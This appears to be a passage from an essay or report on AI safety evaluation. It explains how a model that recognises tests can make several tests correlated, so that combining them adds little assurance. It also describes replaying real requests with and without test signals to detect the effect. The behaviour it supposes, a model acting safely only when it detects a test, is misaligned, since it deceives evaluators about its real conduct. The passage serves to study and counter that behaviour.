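A second test may add no assurance if a model that recognises one test also recognises the other. Suppose a benchmark is clean and an attack fails. If the results were independent, an assessor could multiply their ratios, 0.20 and 0.31, to get 0.06. If the same 20% chance of recognition applies to both tests together, the combined ratio is 0.22, slightly worse than for the benchmark alone. As with the bad labelling guide, the unsafe cases that survive the first check pass the second more easily than safe ones do. Kaur makes the general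 point that if a model adopts a single strategy when it detects a test, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

Testers can look for the effect by sending the same requests with and without the signs of a test. For example, they might replay real user conversations, then put the same requests in a benchmark's usual format and compare the answers. Because the requests are the same, a different mix of topics could not explain a difference in the rate of harmful answers. Equal rates would suggest that the signs the testers removed had no effect, but any signs they overlooked could still have one.

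A harmful answer during a test remains strong evidence, because a model that recognizes it is being tested is usually less likely to give one. However, if the scenario is so artificial that the model treats it as fiction, it might write something it would refuse to write for a real user. Testers can check this by repeating the request in a more realistic setting.
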